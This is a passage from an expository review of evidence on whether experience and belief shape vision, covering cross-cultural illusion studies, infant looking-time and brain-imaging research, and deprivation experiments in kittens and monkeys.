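|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 1.39 | 2.32 |
| Heart | 2.84 | 2.41 |

The original result held up, since people gave a redder answer for a heart on a rectangular background (2.84) than for a rectangle on one (1.39). But if hearts really look redder, a heart on a heart-shaped background should also give 1.39, because the extra redness would cancel, as on El Greco's canvas. It gave 2.41. A rectangle on a heart-shaped background should have given less than 1.39, since the background would already look too red, but it gave 2.32. People seem to have answered with a redder colour whenever there was a heart on the screen. In a replication, many participants guessed what the experiment was about.

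Supporters can still argue that memory matters more when the evidence is poor, as Bayes' rule would suggest. *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, a conference abstract, calls the earlier findings inconclusive and uses a new version of the effect to look for a clearer case. But even if people really see a tinge of yellow, belief need not be the cause. In one study, blurring a picture of a fruit weakened the effect even though people still knew which fruit it was. This suggests a learned link between shape and colour, which would again be slow learning. Other results suggest that belief does play a part, because a plain round tin seems to produce an effect only when it carries the logo of Nivea, a skin cream sold in blue tins.

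### Is the Müller-Lyer illusion learned?

Researchers have also used the Müller-Lyer illusion, Fodor's favourite, as evidence that culture shapes sight. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world. They showed each person 12 versions of the figure, varying the difference in length between the two lines, and asked which line was longer. The illusion strongly affected people in Evanston, Illinois. It affected some other groups much less, and San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa barely at all.

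Segall's team suggested that people learn the Müller-Lyer illusion by living among rectangular buildings. Richard Gregory's explanation was that the line with tails resembles the far corner of a room, and the line with arrowheads resembles the near corner of a building. When two lines make images of the same size, the one that seems further away must be longer, so vision enlarges it. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that psychologists later found similar cultural differences in other illusions made of straight lines.

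In 2006 Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich used Segall's results to argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion, Fodor's best example of a visual system closed to belief, depended on where people grew up. But both sides could have been right, because growing up in buildings with corners might create an illusion that no adult belief could remove.

There is now strong evidence against the theory that culture creates the illusion. In a 2015 study, Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from early life because of dense cataracts in both eyes. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye and covered the eye for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, the children judged several versions of the figure, and every child was susceptible to every version. Even if each child had given only one answer, the chance of all nine guessing the same way as sighted people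 would have been 1 in 512.

Henrich and colleagues objected that the sample was tiny, the measure crude, and the children's earlier sight uncertain. A small sample matters less when every child gives the same result. The crude measure means the study can't show that the illusion was as strong as it would have been with normal experience. Some of the children could probably tell light from dark before surgery, or notice a hand moving close to their faces, but that is very different from seeing the corners of rooms.

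Amir and Firestone add evidence from touch. Blindfolded people who trace raised versions of the figure feel the same illusion. In one study, the line with arrowheads had to be 1.3 times as long as the other to feel equal, and 1.28 times as long to look equal. People blind from birth feel the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people. This is hard to reconcile with Gregory's theory, because the corner of a room makes an arrow shape in an image but not when touched.

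Some animals also see the Müller-Lyer illusion. In 2020 Maria Santacà and Christian Agrillo trained guppies to swim toward the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal, the fish preferred the one with arrow tails at its ends. They had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, where they could see corners only from the inside. However, one study of pet dogs found no sign of the illusion.

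The Müller-Lyer illusion could reflect something people everywhere are able to learn. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves measured distances in scenes of hills, grass and trees, and looked for places where the Müller-Lyer figure would fit the image. Where the version with tails fitted, the real object tended to be longer. Adding scenes with buildings made no difference. But the evidence from newly sighted children makes it less likely that each person learns this regularity by looking. The illusion may not even involve a prior. A computer model of part of the visual system also produced it, so the illusion might be a side effect of how early visual processing combines nearby features.

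Segall's data also have problems. Some of his colleagues were not sure what their interpreters had told people, and one experimenter admitted wanting to correct unexpected answers. The team also excluded anyone who chose the line with tails every time, which removed some of the people whose answers fitted the illusion best. Including everyone would have brought the Zulu group closer to the Western ones. The link with carpentry was weak too. The Bété of the Ivory Coast, who lived in rectangular houses, were among the least susceptible to the illusion, while the Zulu, who mostly lived in round ones, were slightly above average. Sixty years earlier, W. H. R. Rivers had found a stronger illusion among forest-dwelling people in southern India than among the English.

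These findings leave very little support for the idea that people see the illusion only if they grow up among buildings, but the old data are too unreliable to show whether surroundings affect its strength. Schooling doesn't seem to matter much. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* reports that Falk Huettig and colleagues found no difference on 22 illusions, including this one, between people who differed in literacy but had similar social and economic backgrounds. However, they asked only yes-or-no questions, so they could have missed a difference in strength.

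### Circles and rectangles in Namibia

Recent work in Namibia has used other illusions to renew the argument that culture affects perception. Ivan Kroupin and colleagues compared people in Britain and the United States with Himba people, traditionally livestock herders, some of whom live in remote villages. One test used the Coffer illusion, a grid of short lines that most Western viewers see as rectangular panels, like those on a wooden door. It also contains circles, which many people find only after a long search. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of the British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of the villagers saw only circles or saw them first.

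Differences this large are rare in psychology. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* (2025) extends the comparison to several other figures. Rogers (2025) reported the findings under the headline *Culture literally changes how we see the world*. Kroupin and colleagues present the findings as a challenge to Amir and Firestone's view that culture has little influence on basic vision.

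Amir and Firestone suggest that differences in how people see an ambiguous figure may come from attention. The Coffer pattern contains both rectangles and circles, so people who report either shape are correct. They may first find the shape they are used to looking for. That would still be an effect of culture, but a less surprising one than a change in how long a line looks.

Attention is a less convincing explanation for the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines between rows of offset black and white tiles seem to slope. Most of the villagers reported that the lines did not slope, and the lines can't look both parallel and sloping at once. Asking people to tilt the lines until they look parallel would help, because the results would depend less on the wording of a translated question.

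Earlier studies of the Himba used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. The illusion was weaker in traditional villages than in England, but stronger in villagers who had visited a town even once than in those who never had. The visitors may have already differed from the other villagers before they went, rather than learned very quickly from the trip. People had chosen whether to go, some of them for medical reasons, and those who had gone more often did not show a stronger illusion.

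If these cultural differences are real, they probably take years to develop. None of the studies shows that telling a villager about rectangles, or a Londoner about circles, changes how the lines look.

### What "fused with experience" can mean

Evidence suggests that past experience can tune the human visual system to familiar shapes, and that current knowledge can guide attention and help people recognise things, as it does with two-tone images. There is much less evidence that a belief can directly change an object's apparent colour, size or brightness.

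Reading is one of the clearest examples of slow learning, because writing is a recent invention and nobody is born knowing an alphabet. If an experimenter replaces the middle letters of a word with meaningless striped patches, as in "h##d", and shows it from far enough away, readers seem to see real letters there, as in "head" or "hand". The same happens with Arabic words, but only for people who read Arabic.

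Firestone tested whether the meaning of a sentence affects which letters people see. He showed them "She w##t to the doctor for a w##t on her foot", which makes sense only with "went" and "wart". People reported, with some embarrassment, that it said "She west to the doctor for a west on her foot". Their experience of written words apparently filled the gaps, even though they knew the result made no sense.

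## What newborns and infants can see

A reader who sees "west" in "w##t" has had years of practice with letters. To find out what people can see before they learn from experience, researchers can study babies in their first hours and months, starting with newborns, who have had no practice at seeing. Because babies can't read letters off a chart or press a key, researchers infer what babies see from where they look and from their brain activity.

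### How researchers test babies

Babies would rather look at a pattern than a plain surface, and preferential looking uses this to measure how sharply they see. In the method described in *Visual acuity* (Maurer and Lewis, 2001), an experimenter shows a patch of black and white stripes beside a grey patch of the same average brightness, while an observer watches the baby's eyes. The baby's acuity is the width of the finest stripes that it looks at for longer than the grey. A preference shows that the baby can tell the two patches apart, but a lack of preference is harder to interpret, because the baby might see the stripes and not care about them.

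Researchers can use habituation when babies have no initial preference. They show a baby the same thing repeatedly until the baby loses interest, which usually means looking about half as long as at the start. They then compare how long the baby looks at that thing and at something new. A baby who looks longer at the new thing must have noticed a difference and remembered the old thing in some form.

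Violation of expectation uses looking time to study what babies think will happen. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an experiment in which 4.5-month-olds watched a gloved hand let go of a box, either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. The box stayed where it was both times. The babies looked longer when it stayed in mid-air, but not if the hand kept hold of it, so they apparently expected an unsupported box to fall. This inference goes further than the one from habituation. The two events always differ in appearance as well as plausibility, and a baby might look longer because of the appearance.

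Researchers can also measure brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp, can show within a fraction of a second that a baby's brain responds differently to stripes and to grey, even if the baby has little interest in either. However, it is poor at locating the source of the response. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but lags behind it by seconds, and an awake baby has to lie still in a noisy machine. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *How do infants (learn to) see the world?* describes newer ways of analysing such recordings, including decoding, which tests whether brain activity contains information about what the baby was looking at. Successful decoding doesn't show that the baby uses that information or knows what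 the picture is of.

### Sharpness, contrast, colour and depth

Newborns have very blurred sight. They prefer stripes to grey only if each stripe is at least 30 to 60 minutes of arc wide, a minute being a sixtieth of a degree. For stripes 30 centimetres away, the lower figure works out as

300 mm × tan(0.5°) ≈ 2.6 mm

and the higher one as about 5.2 mm. At the same distance, an adult can make out stripes less than a tenth of a millimetre wide. Maurer and Lewis put newborn acuity at about 40 times worse than an adult's, which is enough to see a mother's hair or the rails of a crib but not the details of her face. At six months it is about eight times worse, and it reaches the adult level at four to six years.

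Much of the blur comes from the baby's retina. The cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daylight, are slender and densely packed at the centre of an adult's retina, but a newborn's are stumpy and sparse. Calculations suggest that the newborn's cones are 350 times less efficient at catching light. Measurements of brain responses indicate that acuity improves faster during the first year than tests based on looking do. This may be why *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, which trains a network on blurred pictures, cites studies that found nearly adult acuity at 6 to 12 months.

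Babies also need strong contrast. At three months their sensitivity to it is about a fiftieth of an adult's, according to the same paper. *Postnatal Development of Visual Cortical Function in the Mammalian Brain* reports that this sensitivity improves rapidly between about 5 and 12 weeks, then slowly approaches the adult level, a process that may last into the teens. Colour vision matures earlier. *Visual stimulus structure, visual system neural activity, and visual behavior* reports that even newborns can tell strong colours from white, and that by four to six months babies distinguish hues much as adults do.

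Babies are born without stereo vision, the ability to see depth from small differences between the two eyes' views. *Stereopsis* dates its start to about three months, and *The Active Side of Stereopsis* to between the third and sixth months. Babies first detect the differences produced by things nearer than the point they are looking at, perhaps because near things attract their attention first. The brains of newborn monkeys already respond to differences between the two eyes' views. If the same is true of people, part of what the brain needs for stereo vision is in place months before babies can use it.

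### Faces and sizes in the first days

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved simple drawings across the view of newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow one with scrambled features. Mark Johnson and colleagues found much the same in 1991 with babies in their first hour.

Nine minutes leaves almost no time for learning, so this is some of the best evidence in people for an inherited visual preference. However, what babies inherit may be much simpler than the idea of a face. Maurer and Lewis mention that the face-like pattern newborns turn toward has unrealistically large blobs for eyes and mouth, which fits newborns' poor acuity. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues showed newborns a photograph of a face beside one with its features rearranged so that most were near the top. The babies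 did not prefer the real face, so a general preference for top-heavy patterns could explain why newborns turn toward face-like ones. A year later, Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns preferred the face-like pattern only when the blobs were darker than their background, which they noted fits a face under overhead light, with shadows around the eyes and mouth. Newborns may therefore inherit a preference suited to light from above, but this is much simpler than using shading to tell bumps from dents.

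Newborns also learn quickly. They can recognise their mother by sight, but only if her hair is visible. A baby can't inherit knowledge of its mother's hairline, so it must learn it within days of birth. This fits with newborns' attraction to anything face-like, which leads them to spend a lot of time looking at the people worth learning about.

Size constancy, the ability to see an object as the same size when it moves nearer or further away, also seems to be present in the first days of life. Alan Slater, Anne Mattock and Elizabeth Brown tested it in 1990 with two cubes, one twice as wide as the other. They showed newborns one of the cubes at several distances, then showed both, with the larger cube twice as far away so that the two made images of the same size in the eye. The babies looked longer at the cube they had not seen before, which they could not have picked out by image size alone.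 Ayzenberg and Behrmann report that newborns show a similar constancy for shape. After seeing one shape repeatedly, newborns look longer at a new shape than at the old one shown from a new angle.

These results are a problem for Berkeley, who thought that people learn to see distance by reaching and walking, because newborns have done neither. They might have learned something from a day or two of looking, but they probably could not have learned to see distance through touch.

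### The rod behind the block

Newborns do less well when part of an object is out of sight. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, so that only its two ends were visible. This is a simple example of the inverse problem, because one long rod and two short ones would produce the same image. After the babies habituated, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them.

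The babies looked longer at the two pieces. If they did so because the pieces surprised them, they had presumably seen a single rod behind the block. They showed no such preference when the rod stood still behind the block, so they seemed to rely on the ends moving together. This supports a principle of Spelke's theory of core knowledge, that objects hold together as they move.

The alignment of the two ends matters too. Ayzenberg and Behrmann describe a version in which the ends did not line up, and babies who had habituated to it looked longer at the complete rod. This control rules out the possibility that babies simply find broken rods more interesting.

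Two-month-olds can also see the rod as complete, but in the usual version of the experiment newborns can't. Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces. An empiricist could argue that babies learn in their first two months that things moving together are usually connected. A nativist could reply that newborns' motion vision is too immature for them to notice the common movement. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found some support for the nativist in 2006. When they replaced the smooth movement with a series of jumps, which newborns may find easier to see, newborns responded as though the rod were whole.

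Brain development doesn't give a simple explanation for the newborns' failure. Adults are thought to fill in hidden parts of objects using feedback connections, which run from higher visual areas to lower ones. Ayzenberg and Behrmann report that postmortem studies of infant brains found extremely few of these connections even at four months. If babies see a complete rod at two months, they probably do it in some other way, or with very little feedback.

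### A screen that passes through a box

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than eight or nine months usually don't search for an object after watching someone hide it. He concluded that, to these babies, a hidden object no longer exists. But to search, a baby must plan and carry out an action as well as remember the object. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used looking time to test Piaget's conclusion without requiring babies to search.

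In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman habituated 5.5-month-olds to a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped when it reached the box, after turning 120 degrees. In the other, it turned the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the full turn, apparently because they expected the hidden box to block the screen. They showed no such preference when the box stood beside the screen's path. Two years later, Baillargeon reported the same result with 4.5-month-olds, and with those 3.5-month-olds who had habituated quickly.

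Critics point out that the babies had just spent several minutes watching the full turn. Babies usually prefer to look at something new, but they prefer the familiar thing if they haven't had long enough to take it in. Margoni and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Susan Rose and colleagues in which 3.5-month-olds preferred an object to a new one after 10 seconds with it, but preferred the new one after 30 seconds. For 6.5-month-olds, the corresponding times were 5 and 15 seconds. The babies in the screen experiment might therefore have looked longer at the full turn only because they were still taking it in.

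The control with the box out of the way answers this objection well, because the full turn was just as familiar there and the babies did not prefer it. The 3.5-month-olds who failed to habituate also looked equally at both events, although they should have had the most left to take in. But in 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer reported that babies who had not been through habituation looked longer at the full turn whether or not it was possible. They thought babies simply liked more movement. The original experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that babies know a hidden object still exists.

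### What longer looking measures

An experiment with toy rabbits avoids some of these problems. Baillargeon and Marcia Graber showed 5.5-month-olds a tall rabbit and a short one, each passing behind a screen. They then cut a window high in the screen. The short rabbit could pass below the window unseen, but the tall one should have been visible. Neither appeared in the window, and the babies looked longer when the tall rabbit passed. Richard Bogartz and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which babies watch the rabbit's face and notice only the strip of screen at that height. They would then look longer at the tall rabbit's event because its strip contained the window, which was new.

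Margoni and colleagues find this implausible because the window was about seven times larger than the rabbit's face and the babies saw the two events in alternation. Results from another group of babies are stronger evidence against it. These babies first saw two identical tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and then did not look longer at the tall rabbit's trip. The window was just as new to them, but they had a way to explain the event, since one rabbit could have stopped behind the screen and the other come out.

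This defence comes partly from the person who ran the original experiments, and it leaves a lot of room to explain results after the fact. Margoni and colleagues suggest that babies may fail to look longer at an unexpected event because it was too complicated, because they had seen too many trials, or because they were tired or stressed. They also suggest other causes for the few results in which babies looked longer at the expected event, such as watchfulness toward a character who had behaved badly. Each suggestion is reasonable, and several are supported by experiments. But a critic can fairly ask what pattern of looking would count against the claim that babies have a given expectation, much as Bowers and Davis asked what behaviour would count against a Bayesian model.

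Measures other than looking time have given mixed results. *Investigating looking and social looking measures* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) tested six-month-olds with an object that had openly changed and with one that had been secretly switched for another. Looking time rose about equally in both cases, so it could not separate novelty from a broken expectation. The babies did look more at other people after the secret switch, as if checking for a reaction. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured whether babies' pupils widened when hidden objects behaved in seemingly impossible ways. It found an effect at 18 months but none at 10 months, although looking-time studies report success well before 10 months.

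The best overall evidence that unexpected events attract longer looking comes from Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They combined 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Each study let them calculate two differences:

novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation trial

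expectation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

The expected event was new to the babies but made sense, so the first difference measures interest in change alone. This novelty effect averaged 1.7 seconds, and the second difference, the expectation effect, averaged 2.1 seconds. Babies who habituated quickly showed a larger novelty effect but no larger expectation effect, which suggests that the two are distinct. The expectation effect was also no smaller in studies where the expected event was more novel than the unexpected one, as in the screen experiment.

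There were some signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the expectation effect from 0.29 standard deviations to between 0.17 and 0.23, depending on the method. On average, then, babies look longer at events that adults consider impossible or odd. Any single study's result for a particular age is less certain, because the studies averaged only 25 babies each, and an effect this small is easy to miss or exaggerate in a sample of that size. Most of the studies were also about the actions of people and other agents, and the collection did not include the screen experiment.

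The expectation effect was larger in younger babies. This may not support nativism, because younger babies looked longer at everything, and older babies may need less time to decide that something is wrong.

### What happened when many laboratories repeated the tests

A consortium called ManyBabies has repeated several well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the consortium's first decade. A test in 67 laboratories confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them over ordinary speech. The next three projects produced null results or results opposite to those predicted.

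One of these repeated a 1999 study by Gary Marcus and colleagues. Seven-month-olds had listened to nonsense syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti", and 15 out of 16 then listened longer to new syllables that broke the pattern. The result became a textbook example of babies learning an abstract rule. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested 839 babies in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650. It found no difference in listening time between new syllables that kept the pattern and ones that broke it, and strong statistical evidence that there was no effect. Of the 31 samples, 30 showed no sign of rule learning.

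Another project tested whether babies prefer a character who helps someone up a hill to one who pushes them down. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) reports results from 567 babies. Of those who saw the helper and hinderer, 49.34% preferred the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. The rest saw characters push an inanimate object up or down, and they showed no reliable preference either. The babies chose by hand, so the lack of a preference can't be explained by problems with measuring looking times.

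Neither project was about vision, and the consortium has not yet repeated the rod or screen experiments on this scale. The failures are still a reason for caution about those experiments, which come from the same tradition of small samples. Marcus and colleagues had run three experiments with 16 babies each, all with large effects, and other laboratories had published dozens of studies that seemed to agree. McMillan and colleagues add that larger samples can't show what longer looking means, since babies might look longer out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Another project, *ManyBabies 5*, will test when babies switch from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones, the question raised by critics of the screen experiment.

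### Losing monkey faces

Most of these studies compare babies of different ages, so they can't separate the effects of experience from those of growth. Researchers studying monkey faces also changed what some babies saw. In 2002 Olivier Pascalis, Michelle de Haan and Charles Nelson showed babies a face until they were familiar with it, then showed it next to a new one. Six-month-olds looked longer at the new face whether the faces were human or monkey. Nine-month-olds and adults did so only for human faces.

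Three years later, Pascalis and colleagues had parents regularly show their six-month-olds a picture book of monkey faces, each with its own name, for three months. At nine months, these babies could still tell new monkey faces apart, while babies who had not seen the book could not. In 2009, Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson found that babies lost the ability as usual if their parents called every picture "monkey" or used no names. Seeing the faces was therefore not enough, and the babies probably also needed a reason to attend to what made each face different.

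Psychologists call this loss perceptual narrowing. It is some of the clearest evidence that experience changes vision in the first year, because the two groups of nine-month-olds differed mainly in what they had seen. In 2007 David Kelly and colleagues found a similar narrowing for human faces from unfamiliar ethnic groups, which may be how the other-race effect in adults begins.

"Loss" may be too strong a word, though. A baby who looks equally at two monkey faces might be able to tell them apart but need more time. Joseph Fair and colleagues reported in 2012 that 12-month-olds could distinguish monkey faces if they had longer to study the first one. The experiments also don't explain how six-month-olds came to distinguish monkey faces. Few of them had ever seen a monkey, so the ability must come from something more general, which they could have inherited or learned from looking at people.

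### Scanning two-month-olds

Looking times suggest that young babies can sort some things into categories. Ayzenberg and Behrmann describe an experiment in which three-month-olds who had seen silhouettes from one category, such as cats, looked longer at a silhouette from another, such as dogs. But babies get tired after a few comparisons like this. Clíona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues used fMRI to test many categories at once in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2026).

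Researchers recruited 130 two-month-olds through two Dublin hospitals. According to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026), the babies lay awake on a beanbag in the scanner, wearing sound-cancelling headphones, and watched bright pictures for 15 to 20 minutes. They saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, rubber ducks and shopping carts. Scimex's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* reports that 65 of the babies took part again at nine months. The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* gives smaller numbers, 101 babies at two months and 44 at nine months, along with 17 adults, presumably because some of the babies' scans were too poor to use.

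The main result was that, at two months, pictures from the same category already produced more similar patterns of activity in the ventral visual cortex than pictures from different categories. Adults use this area, which runs along the underside of the brain, to recognise objects. The researchers could work out from a baby's brain activity which category the baby was looking at. They also measured how different the activity patterns were for each of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve categories, and compared these differences with those in adults. If cats and birds produce similar patterns in adults but cats and shopping carts don't, the same should be true of a baby whose brain organises them in the same way. The babies' results correlated with those of adults, somewhat more strongly at nine months than at two. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the similarity extended to the differences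 between living and non-living things and between large and small ones.

A neighbouring area, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, developed later. It supports the perception of shape in adults, but the two-month-olds showed no sign of categories there, and the nine-month-olds showed only slight signs. Cusack suggests that this area may need experience of reaching for and handling objects, which two-month-olds don't have. O'Doherty suggests instead that individual babies may have some organisation there, but that it varies too much between them to show up in a group. The team did not check this.

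The order of development surprised other researchers, many of whom had assumed that areas handling simple features mature before areas handling whole objects. Apurva Ratan Murty, who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that development looks "non-hierarchical", since the ventral area was ahead of the lateral one. The result also seems to conflict with the slow development of higher visual areas in young monkeys. Perhaps a category can be detected in the pattern of activity across a whole area before any part of that area responds to it reliably.

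O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the babies with two networks trained to classify labeled photographs from the internet. The babies' activity patterns resembled those inside the networks, and O'Doherty says that much of the networks' complex category structure was already present at two months. Babies and networks need not acquire this structure in the same way, since the networks learned from labels, which two-month-olds can't use. The comparison suggests that some ways of grouping objects are useful to very different systems, perhaps because cats look more like birds than like shopping carts.

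That explanation also limits what the study can show about the babies' understanding. Three pictures of cats share outlines, textures and colours, so a brain that registers these well will respond to the pictures in similar ways even if it has no concept of a cat. In the university's announcement, O'Doherty goes further, saying that babies' minds were "figuring out to which category they belonged". She is more careful in her interview with The Transmitter, saying that babies can tell a cat from other things but leaving open whether they have any idea what a cat is.

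### How much experience a two-month-old has

Two months seems very young, and a nativist might take the scans as evidence that babies are born with these categories. But a baby of that age has already spent a long time looking. If babies sleep for about 16 hours a day, then by 60 days old they have been awake for

60 × (24 − 16) = 480 hours

and even if they are awake for only six hours a day, the total is 360. By the same calculation, the 5.5-month-olds who watched the screen and the box had been awake for more than 1,300 hours. O'Doherty and colleagues chose categories that babies would usually have come across, so the babies could have learned about some of them by looking. Nature Asia's summary leaves open how much of this organisation comes from experience and how much is present at birth. Scanning babies in their first days would help, as would testing two-month-olds with kinds of object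 they could never have seen.

Abilities missing at birth are just as hard to interpret. Stereo vision and the ability to see the hidden rod as whole may appear when they do because part of the visual system has matured.

Premature babies make it possible to separate the effects of age and experience on acuity. By its due date, a baby born eight weeks early has had eight weeks of light, while a full-term newborn has had almost none. If acuity depended mainly on practice, the premature baby should see better. Maurer and Lewis report that premature babies have worse acuity than full-term babies at birth, but that in most studies the two groups do about equally well at the same age since conception. The extra weeks of looking therefore seem to make little difference at this stage. Some visual experience still seems necessary for acuity to improve, because babies with dense cataracts, who receive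 no patterned light, stay at the newborn level until surgeons remove the cataracts.

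## What happens when early visual experience is missing or altered

Premature birth separates growth from practice at seeing by only a few weeks, so researchers can learn more from animals and people who went without some ordinary visual experience. A kitten raised in the dark still grows, and any visual ability it has when it first sees light must have developed without that experience.

An ability that is missing at that point is harder to interpret. The kitten may have needed sight to develop it, or may have been born with the necessary connections and lost them through disuse. In the 1970s the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb called experience that creates an ability "induction" and experience that preserves one "maintenance". To tell the two apart, researchers have to test some animals before the deprivation has had time to do damage.

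### Kittens with one eye closed

In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported an experiment in which they stitched one eye of each kitten shut for its first two or three months. They then opened the eye and recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex while showing patterns to each eye in turn. In an ordinary cat, about four in five of these cells respond to both eyes, but in the deprived kittens only one of 84 cells responded to the eye that had been closed. The kittens acted as if they were blind when they had to rely on that eye. An adult cat whose eye stayed shut for three months had no such trouble.

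Hubel and Wiesel also recorded from kittens one to three weeks old that had never seen a pattern. Many of the kittens' cells already responded to both eyes, and some responded most strongly to edges at a particular tilt. So the deprived kittens had lost connections from the closed eye that had originally formed without sight.

Disuse alone doesn't explain the loss. In 1965 Wiesel and Hubel reported that when they closed both eyes, more than half of the cells still responded, though many responded abnormally. Each eye had seen as little as the closed eye in the earlier experiment. The two eyes seem to compete for cells, so a closed eye does worse when the other is open. So the effect of missing experience depends partly on what the animal experiences instead.

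Closing a kitten's eye for only three or four days had a large effect during the fourth and fifth weeks of life, but almost none after about three months of age. A critical period is a stretch of early life like this, when missing or altered experience has lasting effects on a capacity. Children have critical periods too, which is why surgeons try to remove dense cataracts in the first weeks or months. A critical period shows when a capacity is vulnerable, but not whether it was learned, since the kittens had one for connections that existed before they opened their eyes.

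### One kitten walks and the other rides

Also in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether seeing is enough for vision to develop or whether an animal also has to move itself. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old and then spent three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, while the other sat in a small gondola that a system of bars moved in the same way. Both kittens saw much the same thing, but it was the first kitten's walking that changed what they saw.

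After about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them toward a table, and blinked at an approaching hand. The carried kittens did neither. Held and Hein then put each kitten on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a surface just below the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The walking kittens stepped off on the shallow side 12 times out of 12, while the carried ones chose the two sides about equally often.

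The experiment with carried kittens is still the best-known evidence that vision needs a body, but it shows only that those kittens had not learned to use sight to guide their own limbs. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving things, so a kitten might see a drop without knowing what it means for its next step. The dark-reared kittens caught up after two days of running around in a lit room, so they had not missed a critical period. Walking may also help partly because it keeps a kitten interested. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens held still could learn to avoid the deep side of a visual cliff if they had something interesting to watch.

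### Monkeys that never saw a face

Newborn babies turn toward face-like patterns, and adult humans and monkeys have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. To find out how much of this depends on experience, two laboratories have raised monkeys without letting them see faces.

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they showed a preference for both human and monkey faces and could tell individuals of either species apart. For the next month, each monkey saw only human faces or only monkey faces. It could soon tell apart faces of the kind it had seen but had great difficulty with the other kind. Sugita concluded that monkeys can process a broad range of faces before they have seen any, and that experience then narrows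 this ability, much as human babies come to find monkey faces hard to tell apart.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) came to the opposite conclusion about where the interest in faces comes from in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. Laboratory staff wearing welders' masks raised three monkeys by hand. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered dummies and several play sessions a day, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. The researchers compared these three with four monkeys raised among other monkeys.

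Brain scans showed that the ordinary monkeys had stable face patches by about 200 days old, while the monkeys raised by masked staff had weak, variable ones or none. These monkeys still had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand patches were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202. When shown 19 photographs containing both faces and hands, the ordinary monkeys looked more at the faces and the others looked more at the hands.

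Arcaro and colleagues propose an explanation that needs no inherited idea of a face. A newborn monkey's higher visual areas already contain a map of the visual field, with some parts devoted to the centre of gaze and others to the edges. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces mostly activate the central part of the map, and cells there become tuned to them. Scenes extend to the edges of the visual field, so scene patches form elsewhere. All monkeys start with the same map and look at things in similar ways, so they develop the same patches in the same places. The ordinary monkeys were looking at faces before their face patches formed, which supports this explanation.

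Arcaro and colleagues argue against the possibility that the face-deprived monkeys were born with face patches that later withered, like the closed eye's connections in the kittens. They say that nobody has found face-selective patches at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, which followed four ordinary infants, describes the patches as emerging during development. Arcaro and colleagues also call the theory of an innate face area that needs faces to survive "essentially unfalsifiable", because such an area is almost impossible to tell apart from a learned one. This is slightly overstated, since they name two findings that would support the theory: category-selective patches at birth and a genetic marker for them. So far, though, the theory lacks the direct evidence of an early structure that the kitten experiments had.

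The two laboratories' results on behaviour are harder to reconcile. Arcaro and colleagues point out that in Sugita's paper, neither the deprived monkeys' preference for faces nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant, although both were in the control animals. This weakens Sugita's evidence, but it doesn't show that the deprived monkeys had no preference, since a test on a small group can easily miss a real one. *Face processing in animal models*, a review of such work, still takes Sugita's result as a sign of an innate response to faces. It also cites a study of rhesus monkeys raised without faces and tested at three weeks old.

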